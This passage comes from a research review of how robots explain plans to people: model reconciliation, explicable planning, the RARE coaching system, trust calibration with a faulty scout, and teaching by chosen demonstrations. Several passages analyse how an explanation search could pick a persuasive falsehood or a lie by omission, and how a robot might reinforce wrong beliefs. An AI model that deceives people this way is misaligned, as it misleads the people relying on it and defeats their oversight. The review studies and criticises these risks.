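With $n$ differences there are $2^n$ possible models, and checking each one requires solving a planning problem. Chakraborti and colleagues measured how this affects search time in BlocksWorld, a standard test in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks. Their program found the shortest explanation in 2 to 19 seconds when there were three differences, and in 48 seconds to almost two hours when there were ten. The explanations were often much shorter than the full list of differences. In another set of BlocksWorld problems with ten differences, two or three facts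 were enough, and one or two were enough for a simulated Mars rover. But in a delivery problem with five differences, the shortest explanation needed four or five facts.

### Explaining as the robot and judging as the commander

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (2018), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested the theory on people in a mock rescue. The paper appeared at the 2019 Human-Robot Interaction conference.

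In the first study, 22 people took the robot's part. They saw the true map, with the robot's route on it, beside a teammate's outdated map, and marked on the outdated map whatever changes would convince the teammate that the route was correct and the best available. Each person explained 12 routes. The 12 participants who got no further instructions mostly gave full patches. The researchers asked the other 10 to use as little information as they could, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. Few people in either group wrote plan patches.

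The researchers wrongly expected people to leave out irrelevant details without being told to. They suggest people included them because the full lists were short and nobody was in a hurry, which would not be true of a real rescue. The study is also weak evidence that people naturally explain plans by correcting models, because the researchers showed participants how to mark changes on a map and then told them to do it. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) acknowledge this when they report the studies again in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*.

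Participants tended to agree that map changes were necessary but were less sure that they were sufficient, and many added notes in their own words. Some compared the route with others that the teammate might prefer, or added up the costs. Some explanations left out facts that the teammate could work out by watching. For example, if the robot has already driven down a corridor that the teammate thought was blocked, the robot doesn't need to say that the corridor is open.

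In the second study, 27 other people played the commander on the same 12 maps. They saw a map that might be out of date and a route proposed by the robot, and had to say whether the route was the best possible or only workable. They could ask for an explanation before answering. The software chose the explanation at random from the full patch, the plan patch and the minimally complete explanation. On up to six of the maps, some participants saw a different route, closer to what they would expect from their own map.

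A correct judgement earned 50 points and a wrong one cost 20. Asking for an explanation cost 5, and passing cost nothing. The researchers also threatened a penalty of 400 points for accepting a route that could not be driven at all, though they included no such routes. Higher scores earned bonuses of up to $10. Leaving the threat aside, a participant whose chance of being right was $p$ could expect

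$$50p - 20(1-p) = 70p - 20$$

points from answering. An explanation was therefore worth buying if it raised that chance by more than $5/70$, or about 7 percentage points.

Participants who asked for explanations usually judged the routes correctly, whichever kind they received. Most agreed that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

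This result is weak evidence of good judgement because "the best possible" was always the right answer after a full patch or a minimally complete explanation, so a participant who believed anything the robot told them would have scored perfectly. The plan patches were a better test, because on some maps they showed only that the route would work, and participants generally noticed this. Chakraborti and colleagues say there were four such maps in one place but list five in another, which leaves the right answer unclear for only one explanation type on one map in twelve. More seriously, the study had no comparison group without explanations, and its analysis of correct judgements left out everyone who had not asked for an explanation, so it doesn't show how much the explanations improved people's judgement.

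According to the theory, people should ask for an explanation when, and only when, they can see a better plan. When their map showed a shorter route than the robot's, participants didn't ask in about 40% of cases. When the robot's route was already the best on their map, they still asked about a third of the time. (The exact percentages are uncertain, since the paper counts 382 cases that required explanations, but 27 people judging 12 maps makes only 324 cases in total.) Sreedharan and colleagues attribute the unnecessary requests partly to the scoring, which made people cautious, and partly to the difficulty of finding the best route by eye. The same difficulty could account for the missing requests, since someone who overlooked the shorter route would have called the robot's route the best and been right by accident.

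### Driving the way the commander expects

A robot can follow an explicable plan, one that matches the person's expectations, instead of explaining an odd one. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, tested this with a simulated self-driving car. Twenty licensed drivers watched the car and marked each action as explicable or not. From these marks, software learned to estimate how explicable a plan would seem from how far its actions and their effects differed from those of an expected plan. A planner then used the estimates to choose plans for 13 new problems. Ten people scored these plans higher than the most efficient ones on all 13 problems.

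In six of the problems, the explicable plan was also optimal under the robot's model. For example, a car can switch on its indicator before or after changing lanes, and both plans use the same actions and are optimal. The explicable plan was not optimal for a Fetch robot that delivered drinks and electronic devices. The optimal plan carried both on one tray, but raters preferred separate trips, with good reason, because a drink might spill on the electronics. An expectation that looks mistaken may reflect a drawback that the robot's designers left out of its model.

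Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let a robot choose between explaining and conforming, or do some of each. Their planner picks a plan $\pi$ and an explanation $\mathcal{E}$ together, so that the plan works in the robot's model and looks best in the person's updated model. Among such pairs, it minimises

$$|\mathcal{E}| + \alpha \left( C(\pi, M_R) - C(\pi^*, M_R) \right),$$

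where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of facts the robot has to explain and the bracket is the extra cost of not following its best plan. If $\alpha$ is zero, the robot will do any amount of extra work to avoid explaining. If $\alpha$ is large, it follows its best plan and explains as much as necessary.

In a rescue demonstration, the robot had to explain three facts if it took its best route. It could instead slowly clear rubble from a passage and explain only one fact. It had to explain at least one because the route the commander expected was blocked.

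The 12-map study included plans of all three kinds, with these averages:

| Plan | Facts explained | Cost to the robot | Extra cost | Preferred if $\alpha$ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's optimal plan | 2.5 | 5.5 | 0 | above 0.5 |
| Balanced plan | 1 | 8.5 | 3 | between 0.13 and 0.5 |
| Explicable plan | none | 16 | 10.5 | below 0.13 |

The last column comes from applying the formula to the averages as if they described a single problem. For instance, the balanced plan scores $1 + 3\alpha$, which is less than the optimal plan's 2.5 when $\alpha$ is below 0.5. The thresholds are rough because the averages come from different sets of cases. Still, the explicable plan had almost three times the cost of the optimal one, and it let the robot leave only two or three facts unstated. That trade could be worthwhile over a very poor radio link, but rarely otherwise.

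The balanced plan is also a compromise only from the robot's side. Participants asked for explanations about as often for balanced plans as for optimal ones, because both looked suboptimal on the participants' maps. The formula does not count the effort of checking a plan or reading an explanation. That effort may differ a lot between people, since participants fell into two groups, one that asked about most odd-looking routes and one that seldom did. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest learning a value of $\alpha$ for each person.

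Explicable plans also fail to correct the mistaken expectations of a teammate who has to predict the robot. If the robot clears rubble to follow the route on the commander's map, she has no reason to update the map, and she will be just as surprised when the expected route is impossible. Kulkarni and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, a robot could deceive people by reinforcing their wrong expectations.

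The planner in *Expectation-Aware Planning* treats explaining as an action the robot can schedule along with driving and clearing rubble, so the planner can choose when to explain as well as what to say. It also accounts for what people learn by watching, so the robot can demonstrate a skill instead of describing it.

### From judging a plan to making one

The commanders in the 12-map study judged plans that the robot had already shown them, but nobody asked them to predict its next route. Model reconciliation should let a commander predict the route if she knows the robot's goal and plans as well as the robot does, because she can then use the corrected map to work out the best route herself. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* explicitly assumes that people plan this well. The pattern of requests for explanation suggests that they don't, even on a small map.

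*VizXP* (Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2021) provides somewhat better evidence because it made people use what they had been told. It tested whether pictures convey model corrections better than text, which most earlier systems used. The study taught 200 people, recruited online, a simple delivery problem in which trucks and aeroplanes had to move a package between two cities. Each person learned a version with one kind of error. It either left out the rule that planes could fly only between airports or gave the wrong starting place for the package.

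Participants first made a plan that worked in their faulty version, using software that checked their steps. The 169 who succeeded and passed the attention checks then received an explanation of the error. One group got only text, while the other also got a map and a diagram of the conditions for each action, with the wrong and missing conditions highlighted in colour. Everyone then answered seven questions about the explanation and tried to correct their plan without the software's checks.

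| Measure | Text | VizXP |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly, out of 7 | 4.76 | 5.40 |
| People who corrected their plan | 62.7% | 69.8% |
| Average time to correct it | 251 seconds | 203 seconds |

Only the difference in comprehension was statistically significant. Kumar and colleagues expect that the difference in corrected plans would also become significant with more participants if the percentages stayed the same, but this is a weak argument because the same is true of almost any difference. The results suggest that pictures helped people understand the correction, but it is unknown whether they helped people act on it.

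The failure rate in both groups matters more for the rescue commander. Each person had a single kind of error to fix, as much time as they needed and a plan of their own to start from, yet about a third did not produce a plan that worked. Eleven people answered at least six of the seven questions correctly and still failed. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to slips in entering the plan. These people may also have understood the new fact but not seen everything it changed. In that case, correcting a person's model would not be enough, and a robot might do better to state the consequence as well: "Corridors A and C are blocked, so I will use B for every trip to the north rooms."

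### Explanations that persuade without being true

An explanation counts as successful if it makes the plan look best in the commander's updated model, so a false statement can succeed. The robot could tell her that B now takes only 3 minutes. Her map would then show B at 3, A at 4 and C at 5, and she would accept the route. This one lie would achieve the same result as two true facts, so a search for the shortest explanation would choose it if designers dropped the requirement that changes agree with the robot's model. The lie would cause harm later, when she sent a medic down corridor A or counted on reaching the room in 3 minutes.

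The 12-map study could not have detected this deception, because it measured whether people judged the robot's route to be the best. A deceived commander would have given the right answer and perhaps reported more trust. To tell true explanations from merely persuasive ones, researchers would have to ask participants about something else, such as how long the trip will take or which way a person on foot should go.

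The original 2017 paper already points out that a planner free to depart from its own model could deceive people, and calls for research on white lies. *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2019) puts such cases to participants in a thought experiment and compares them with the ethics of what doctors tell patients.

Omissions are harder to judge. Sreedharan and colleagues, in their 2024 book, reserve the word "lie" for statements that the system has marked as false, but they observe that a minimal explanation may amount to a lie by omission if it relies on the person's mistakes. The Fetch robot's one-fact explanation does this, because telling the user that moving requires a tucked arm satisfies him only as long as he doesn't know about the lowered torso. Telling the commander about A and C does not depend on her ignorance of the fallen wall, since B would still be the best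 route if she knew about it. Minimally monotonic explanations never depend on such ignorance, which is an argument for preferring them even when they are longer and take more time to compute.

The book also questions explanations that a system reconstructs after the fact. If the software chose an action in some other way and then found a model that would justify it, the explanation is unfaithful, even if the model describes the world accurately.

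### When the robot does not know what the commander believes

All of this requires the robot to have a copy of the person's model. The 2017 paper assumes it has one, written in the same planning language as the robot's own model. This assumption is reasonable at the start of a rescue, because the robot has the blueprint that the commander was given. It becomes less reasonable as the day goes on and she hears things over the radio that the robot's copy of her model may not include.

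Sreedharan and colleagues (the 2021 paper) handle uncertainty by marking individual facts that the person may or may not believe. If the robot cannot tell whether the commander has heard about A or about C, there are four possible versions of her map. With $k$ uncertain facts there are $2^k$ versions. If version $M_i$ has probability $p_i$, the robustness of an explanation is the total probability of the versions in which it works:

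$$R(\mathcal{E}) = \sum_{i \,:\, \pi^* \text{ is best in } M_i + \mathcal{E}} p_i.$$

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the commander has heard about A. Telling her only about C then has a robustness of at least 0.8. Telling her about both A and C has a robustness of 1, and Sreedharan and colleagues call such an explanation conformant.

Checking every version separately would be slow, so the software checks two extreme ones. In the most permissive version, every uncertain fact takes the value that makes planning easiest, so A and C are both open. In the most restrictive version, both are blocked. Any plan that works in some version also works in the permissive one, so if no plan there is better than the robot's, none is better in any other version. If the robot's plan works in the restrictive version, it works in all of them. This shortcut reduced the computing time from 936 seconds to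 292 when there were 16 possible versions, but gave no advantage when there were two.

To be certain that its explanation works, the robot has to tell people things they already know, which may annoy them and reduce their trust in it. It can instead ask the commander whether she has heard that corridor A is blocked, and leave that fact out if she has. The same mathematics applies to a team whose members believe different things, because one conformant explanation can satisfy all of them. In one example, a robot justifies a meeting point to a commander outside and a rescuer inside with three facts, one of which only the rescuer needs.

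These methods still require someone to list the facts the person might be wrong about. Suppose the commander thinks the robot can climb over rubble. Telling her that A and C are blocked won't make B look better to her. If nobody listed the robot's climbing ability as uncertain, the software will still report that it has explained the route in every possible version of her model. The inspection robot had the same weakness when nobody had written the predicate that described a fault.

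Sreedharan and colleagues also mention work that learns from interaction which explanations people want, without an explicit model of the person. This removes the need for a list, but it makes the problem of persuasion worse. A system that learns from people's satisfaction will learn to give explanations that satisfy them, and it has no model of their beliefs that anyone could use to check whether those explanations leave them better informed.

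Finally, the robot's map may be wrong. Reconciliation in its basic form only moves the person's model towards the robot's, so a robot using it would treat any disagreement as the commander's mistake. Sreedharan and colleagues accept that a full dialogue would let the robot revise its own model too, but they leave that outside their framework. If an engineer has just told the commander that the ceiling in corridor B is about to collapse, her map needs no correction, and a robot that persuades her to accept the route through B would leave them both with a wrong map.

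## A robot that explains a partner's mistake in a shared puzzle

The rescue commander only judged the robot's route. If she had been steering a second robot, her choices would have been evidence about her map, since someone who heads for a blocked corridor probably doesn't know about the rubble. *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, 2019) describes a system called RARE (Reward Augmentation and Repair through Explanation), which infers from a partner's moves what she has misunderstood about the task and then tells her. A robot running RARE talks about its partner's policy, unlike the inspection robot, which answered questions about its own.

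### Inferring what a partner does not know

RARE assumes that a partner who makes a bad move plans well but has an incomplete reward function, meaning they don't know everything that earns or loses points. The robot must know the complete reward function, so RARE, like basic model reconciliation, can correct the person but not the robot.

The paper's example is a small grid where entering the top left cell earns 10 points, entering the top right cell earns 100, and either one ends the task. RARE trains a policy on each subset of these rewards that the partner might know about. Each policy predicts how someone who knows about only those rewards would move.

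| Rewards the partner knows about | Where she heads | Points she earns |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Nowhere in particular | Unpredictable |
| Only the 10 | Top left | 10 |
| Only the 100 | Top right | 100 |
| Both | Top right | 100 |

The last two partners behave identically, so the robot can't distinguish them by watching. The same ambiguity arises in inverse reinforcement learning, but it does no harm here because neither partner needs correcting. RARE also has far fewer candidates than inverse reinforcement learning, since it includes only subsets of the true reward function.

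RARE compares the candidates using hidden Markov models, a standard tool for inferring something unseen from a sequence of visible events. It builds one model per candidate to calculate how probable the observed moves would be if that candidate were true. Suppose that on each move, a partner who knows only about the reward of 10 has a 0.9 probability of stepping left, while one who knows about both rewards has a 0.1 probability of doing so by mistake. Two steps to the left then have a probability of 0.81 under the first candidate and 0.01 under the second. If these were the only candidates and seemed equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule would give the first a probability of about 99%.

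Tabrez and colleagues propose a different score for candidate $o_i$, given the observed moves $T$:

$$\frac{\exp\left(P(T \mid o_i)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(P(T \mid o_j)\right)}.$$

This formula ranks the candidates in the same order but separates them much less. In the example, it gives the first candidate 69%. Any long sequence of moves is improbable under every candidate, so after ten steps to the left on a larger grid, the score would drop to 59%, even though the evidence would be overwhelming. Replacing each probability with its logarithm would fix this and reproduce Bayes' rule.

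### Choosing a correction and deciding to speak

Once the robot has chosen the most likely candidate, it simulates the rest of the task with that candidate's policy and adds up the reward. A partner who knows only about the 10-point reward will end with 10 points. The robot then repeats the simulation with each policy whose reward function contains exactly one more piece. Adding the 100-point reward raises the total by 90, so the robot explains that piece. It uses a template to produce a sentence that gives the partner's action, the state in which she will fail and the piece of the reward function responsible.

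Correcting one piece at a time keeps the message short, but it fails when two facts are useful only together. If the rescue commander were driving, telling her only about corridor A would send her into C, where she would also get stuck. Neither correction would help by itself, so the robot would give neither.

RARE decides whether to speak by solving a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the robot can't see part of the state, here what the partner knows, and has to work with probabilities. Speaking is one of the robot's actions, along with its physical ones. It doesn't advance the task directly, but it can change what the partner does next. On the grid, if the partner has probability $p$ of not knowing about the 100 and the penalty for interrupting is $c$ points, speaking is worthwhile when $90p > c$. With a 5-point penalty, the robot should speak whenever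 $p$ is above about 6%.

More recent systems make a similar choice when a person is wrong about objects. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) stays silent about a person's false belief until the belief blocks the task. When a man can't find an apple because it is no longer where he thinks it is, the robot fetches it from the refrigerator. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026), a robot lists the objects whose positions a person is wrong about, and a language model selects the ones that matter for the person's current activity.

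RARE's calculation assumes that telling the partner about a reward makes her know it, even if she isn't listening or doesn't believe the robot.

### A Sudoku game with a robot arm

Tabrez and colleagues tested RARE with 26 people aged 18 to 30, all with backgrounds in science or engineering. Each played a colour version of Sudoku with Sawyer, a robot arm built for factories. They had to fill a six-by-six grid with blocks in six colours. No row could contain the same colour twice, and no block could touch another of the same colour, even diagonally.

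The person and the robot worked at the same time. Each filled the three rows on their own side and finished in the middle, where their blocks met. A block that broke no rule could therefore still ruin the game several moves later. For example, red might be the only colour left for the last cell in the person's row when the robot had already placed a red block beside it.

Before placing a block, the person had to put it in a staging area and solve a multiplication problem. This gave the robot time to interrupt if the block would make the game impossible to finish. One group heard only that the move would lead to failure, while another also heard which rule it would eventually force them to break. People could still return the block at that point, but they couldn't take it back once they had placed it. If they placed a losing block anyway, the robot ended the game.

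People who made no losing moves heard no warnings and formed a third group. The other two groups had ten people each, which leaves six in this one. These six differed from the others in how well they had played, so comparisons with them are hard to interpret.

In a questionnaire after the game, people who heard reasons rated the robot as significantly more helpful than did people who heard bare warnings (p < 0.009) or nothing (p = 0.013). They also rated it as more intelligent than did people who heard nothing (p = 0.003), but not significantly more than did people who heard bare warnings (p = 0.225), which is the comparison that isolates the effect of reasons. The paper still reports its hypothesis about intelligence as confirmed. Ratings of the robot's sociability did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.1).

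The most striking result was that 8 of the 10 people who heard bare warnings went on to lose the game, compared with 2 of the 10 who heard reasons. Tabrez and colleagues had not planned to measure this. They had expected bare warnings to make games longer, since the robot warned both groups in time. The paper reports no significance test for these counts, but Fisher's exact test, calculated here, gives a p-value of about 0.02. With so few people, the size of the effect is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with a difference in failure rates anywhere from about 16 to 80 percentage points.

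### Why the reasons worked

Comments from people who had ignored warnings given without reasons suggest that they didn't believe the robot. The move looked legal to them, and the robot didn't explain why it was a mistake. Of the two people who lost despite hearing reasons, one was too absorbed in the game to take in what the robot said, and the other had started to treat the robot as an opponent.

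The experiment is weaker evidence for RARE's account of mistakes. All the participants had learned the rules and practised on single-move test puzzles beforehand, so few of them can have been missing part of the reward function. They struggled to look ahead, which RARE assumes people do well. The robot had also learned every solution to the board in advance, so it could have recognised a losing move without inferring anything about the player. Naming the rule may have helped by showing people where on the board to look for problems.

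The explanation may also have helped just because a warning with a reason sounds more authoritative. One player said the robot had explained why a move was wrong "even though it was the right move", and that the reasons had made the robot easy to trust. This player apparently followed the advice without being convinced by it. That did no harm in the game, because the robot's warnings were reliable. Tabrez (2024), summarizing the work later in *Autonomous Policy Explanations for Effective Human-Machine Teaming*, takes the difference in failures as a sign that people trust robots more when the robots explain their corrections. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show whether players would have trusted a mistaken correction just as much.

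It also doesn't show that anyone became better at predicting the robot. The mismatch was about the consequences of the person's own move, so a player could accept that a red block will cause trouble and still not know which colour Sawyer will pick up next.

### Imagined rewards and larger tasks

RARE can detect rewards that a partner doesn't know about, but not ones she wrongly believes exist. Ordinary Sudoku forbids repeating a symbol in a column, but this version did not. A player who assumed it did would keep rejecting valid blocks. None of RARE's candidates would explain her behaviour, because the column rule is not part of the true reward function.

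The number of candidates also doubles with each piece added to the reward function. The Sudoku game has three pieces (the two rules and winning), which give 8 candidates, but twenty pieces would give more than a million. To limit this number, Tabrez and colleagues suggest making assumptions about what the partner already knows, or considering only some of the subsets.

Their successor system, SPEAR, builds explanations from combinations of predicates, as the inspection robot did. Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes (2021) report in *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation* that SPEAR runs substantially faster than the previous best method and handles larger problems. It can also describe a whole region at once. Tabrez gives the example of a visitor escaping a burning building, who may not know where Conference Room 3 is but will understand that the north half of the building is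 on fire. Studies of whether such explanations help people were still under way in 2024.

### A scouting robot with a faulty camera

A robot that is sometimes wrong provides a better test of how giving reasons affects people. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) had people search the buildings of a simulated town with a robot scout. The robot scanned each building and declared it safe or dangerous, and the person chose whether to put on protective gear. Entering a dangerous building without gear was fatal and forced the team to start again, but putting the gear on or taking it off took about 30 seconds.

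The analysis covered 140 people, each of whom played three missions. The robot was always right for some people, but for others it had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so it called some dangerous buildings safe. It gave its verdict alone, added how confident it was, or reported what its chemical sensor, camera and microphone had detected.

Explanations made no significant difference when the robot was always right, but a very large one when it was faulty. People who heard only the faulty robot's verdicts succeeded in 52% of their missions, compared with 97% of those who also heard confidence levels and 94% of those who also heard sensor readings. Explanations also raised average trust in the faulty robot's ability from 4.3 out of 7 to more than 6, but did not significantly change how often people followed its advice.

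That last figure probably combines two opposite changes. Wang and colleagues give the share of decisions that matched the robot's advice, the share that were correct, and the robot's error rate, which was 16.7%. If each group met errors at that rate, these figures imply the following:

| Explanation from the faulty robot | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 78% | 57% |
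| Confidence level | 96% | 28% |
| Three sensor readings | 91% | 34% |

These are this report's rough estimates from group averages, and teams that had to restart may have encountered more or fewer errors. But the estimates suggest that people learned when to believe the robot, which is more useful than believing it more often.

The explanations could teach them this because good and bad advice came with different explanations. When the camera missed a gunman, the microphone might pick up an unfriendly conversation, and the conflict between the two sensors lowered the robot's confidence. *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (2016), by the same researchers, adds a version that reported only the chemical sensor and the camera. With the faulty robot, people who heard this version succeeded in 43% of missions and trusted the robot no more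 than people who heard no explanation. A report that the camera had seen nothing did not help them decide whether the camera had missed something.

The results have two limitations. All 18 people the second paper excluded for incomplete data came from groups that heard explanations, so the exclusions may have removed the most careless members of those groups. The paper also measured understanding only by self-rating. People who heard confidence levels felt they understood how the robot made decisions, although a percentage does not explain this and could not have shown them that the camera was broken.

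### When advice needs a reason

Sawyer spoke only to prevent a losing move, but a robot that gives advice all the time needs to choose which advice to justify. Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, propose that it justify advice that is likely to surprise the person. Their test case is a maze where drones scan for buried treasure and suggest a route to a human digger.

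The robot can't see what route the digger has in mind, so it assumes she still expects to follow its last recommendation. It then measures how far the new one departs from that in two ways. The first, $D$, is the difference between the reward the robot expects from the new route and the reward it thinks she expects from the old one. The second, $T$, covers the squares that lie on one route but not on both:

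$$T = \sum_{s'} \delta^{\,d(s',\,s_h)},$$

where $d(s', s_h)$ is the distance from the digger to square $s'$ and $\delta$ is a number below 1, so that nearby changes count for more. If $\delta$ is 0.9, a changed square one step away adds 0.9 and one ten steps away adds 0.35. The value of a justification is

$$V = \max(\alpha D,\ \beta T,\ \gamma D + \kappa T),$$

with weights that the designer tunes. The robot gives a reason when $V$ exceeds the cost of interrupting.

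Ten graduate students in robotics and related fields watched recordings of the game and rated how useful a justification would be at various moments. Moments chosen by this rule averaged 4.16 out of 5, compared with 2.74 for every fourth turn and 2.34 for every turn. The ratings are expert spectators' opinions, so they don't establish that the timing helps players.

In a second study, 91 people played the game online. The rule set the timing of explanations for all the groups that received reasons. Some heard a comparison of outcomes, such as how many moves it would take to find treasure by the new and old routes. Others saw a map of the drones' probability estimates for the treasure's location before and after the change. A control group got recommendations without reasons.

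| Measure | Outcome comparison | Probability map | No reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that followed the advice | 83.1% | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| Treasures found | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Time per move when a reason was due | 1.7 seconds | 2.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| Trust, out of 7 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

People who heard outcome comparisons followed the drones most and found the most treasure, but they trusted the drones significantly less than people who saw the maps did. A designer who measured only trust would have chosen the maps, even though people who saw them did not find significantly more treasure than people who were given no reason.

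The outcome comparisons may have worked by discouraging thought, since they give a person little to examine or dispute. People thought for longer when they saw the maps. Following the advice helped because the drones were good at finding treasure. Luebbers and colleagues warn that with poor advice the same comparisons would probably have misled people, and they recommend maps when the person is likely to know better than the robot. They did not test this with incompetent drones. The recommendation also requires the designer or the robot to know in advance whether the person or the robot is the better judge.

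### Warranted reliance or compliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the standard definitions of over-reliance, which is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. Avoiding both requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, whereas someone who merely complies will do well only if the adviser is usually right.

Recent experiments with on-screen AI advice mostly find that explanations increase compliance. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and three quarters also saw its reasons. Neutrally worded reasons made people follow the model significantly more often, but none of the reasons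 made them more accurate. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a similar pattern when 240 people judged the prices of used cars. Explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was correct. This improved their accuracy on average because the AI was right 75% of the time. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing an AI's answer raised people's accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. With explanations added, accuracy was 48.8%, although people's confidence rose.

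Fewer studies have used robots. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), Webb, Huang and colleagues had 38 people play a firefighting game in which a robot declined to help them immediately. Trust fell just as far whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but it recovered better afterwards when the robot did. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a healthcare robot contradicted what a person remembered. People tended to side with the robot and assume the person had forgotten something, whether the robot revealed a little or a lot about how well it was performing.

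The faulty scout is the exception, probably because its explanations contained evidence of its own errors. A reason can also support good judgement if the person can check it. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) advises caution in giving reasons that nothing in the surroundings confirms. In the Sudoku game, the board did confirm them, since a player who heard that two red blocks would end up side by side could look for where that would happen. To find out whether players checked the board or just obeyed, researchers could have Sawyer object to some good moves and name a rule each time. Players who checked would place those blocks anyway.

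## Teaching people a robot's policy through chosen demonstrations

A player who obeys Sawyer's warnings may still not know which block Sawyer will pick up next. Michael Lee, Henny Admoni and Reid Simmons, roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University, have tested prediction more directly. In their experiments, people watch a simulated robot in a few chosen situations and then draw the path they expect it to take in new ones. They have to infer the robot's reward function from its moves, whereas RARE inferred a person's.

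People often can't work out a robot's policy just by watching it, because several different policies would produce the same actions in every state they see. A robot that chooses its demonstrations can show the states where those policies differ. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017) proposed an early version of this, in which the robot selects examples on the assumption that people will infer from them what it is trying to maximise.

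### What a taxi's detours reveal

Suppose a delivery taxi loses 1 point for every step it takes and $c$ points for every mud square it crosses. A co-worker knows the penalty for a step but not the penalty for mud. In the first demonstration, a mud square lies on the direct route, and the taxi takes two extra steps to go round it. It loses 2 points to avoid the mud, so $c$ must be greater than 2. In the second demonstration, going round a mud square would take four extra steps, and the taxi drives straight through, so $c$ must be less than 4.

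The co-worker can now predict the taxi's behaviour on some maps she has never seen. If two mud squares lie on the direct route, the penalty for crossing them is $2c$, which is between 4 and 8.

| Extra steps needed to avoid both squares | Cost of the detour | What the taxi will do |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 4 | Go round |
| Six | 6 | Undecided |
| Eight | 8 | Drive through |

So the taxi must take a four-step detour here, although it refused one of the same length in the second demonstration. With a six-step detour, it will go round if $c$ is above 3 and drive through if $c$ is below 3, and nothing she has seen tells her which. (In Lee and colleagues' own version, mud costs exactly three times as much as a step, so the two routes would tie.)

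To generalise this reasoning, they write the reward as a weighted sum of features, $R = \mathbf{w}^\top \phi$. The vector $\phi$ records the features of each move, such as taking a step or crossing mud, and $\mathbf{w}$ contains their weights. Since the robot always takes a best route, the route it shows must score at least as well as any alternative. If $\mu$ stands for the feature totals along a route, this means

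$$\mathbf{w}^\top \left( \mu_{\text{shown}} - \mu_{\text{alternative}} \right) \ge 0.$$

In the first demonstration, the taxi crossed no mud and took two extra steps, while the alternative crossed one mud square and took none. With weights of $-c$ for mud and $-1$ for a step, the condition becomes

$$(-c)(0-1) + (-1)(2-0) = c - 2 \ge 0,$$

which is the lower limit on $c$, except that it also allows a tie.

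The taxi in the experiments could also gain points at recharge stations, so people had three weights to learn. Multiplying all three by the same positive number doesn't change the taxi's behaviour, so the software treats the possible combinations as points on a sphere. Each demonstration rules out part of the sphere, and the remaining area measures how uncertain a perfect reasoner would still be about the weights.

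The same geometry predicts which tests people will get wrong. A test is hard if few of the weights a learner still considers possible would lead her to the right route. In one experiment, people answered 86% of easy tests correctly, 71% of medium ones and 40% of hard ones.

### Easy examples first

In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2019) looked for the smallest set of demonstrations that would teach a reward function to a perfect reasoner. Such a set tends to consist of demonstrations in which the best choice only narrowly beats an alternative, because these put the tightest limits on the reward function's weights. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that people would need easier examples first.

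The researchers recruited 162 people online for two studies. Participants saw three small grid worlds, including the taxi's and one in which each move carried a smaller penalty after the robot picked up a skateboard. The researchers told them which features mattered but not the weights, and drew mud and other objects as plain coloured shapes so nobody could guess which were bad. After watching the examples for each world, participants drew the best route on six new maps.

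In the first study, 54 people saw two or three examples per world. Those whose examples carried the most information by the geometric measure got 61% of the tests right, compared with 67% for those whose examples carried the least. The difference was not significant, but it was in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts. People also rated the examples that scored highest on the geometric measure as the least informative.

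In the second study, 108 people saw five examples per world. One group saw them in order of increasing difficulty, another saw the same examples in reverse, and a third saw only hard ones. Overall scores were almost identical, and reversing the order made no difference to scores on easy or medium tests. On hard tests, people who saw only hard examples got 46% right, while those who progressed from easy to hard got 34%. Lee and colleagues suggest that some people may have matched hard tests to similar hard examples without working out any weights.

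How the examples were presented mattered more. Some people saw uncluttered maps that changed little from one example to the next, so a new mud patch and the resulting detour stood out. They got 45% of the hard tests right, compared with 31% for people who saw cluttered maps that changed a lot. However, the people with uncluttered maps rated their examples as more puzzling.

### Examples that contradict expectations

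The geometric measure also depends on which alternatives the learner compares with the demonstration. The 2021 software used routes that depart from the robot's by one action and then continue as well as possible. Some of these routes look absurd to a person, such as avoiding a mud patch on the way out and driving through it on the way back. Someone who has just seen the taxi go round a mud square may think mud is terrible, and will compare the next demonstration with a route that avoids it entirely.

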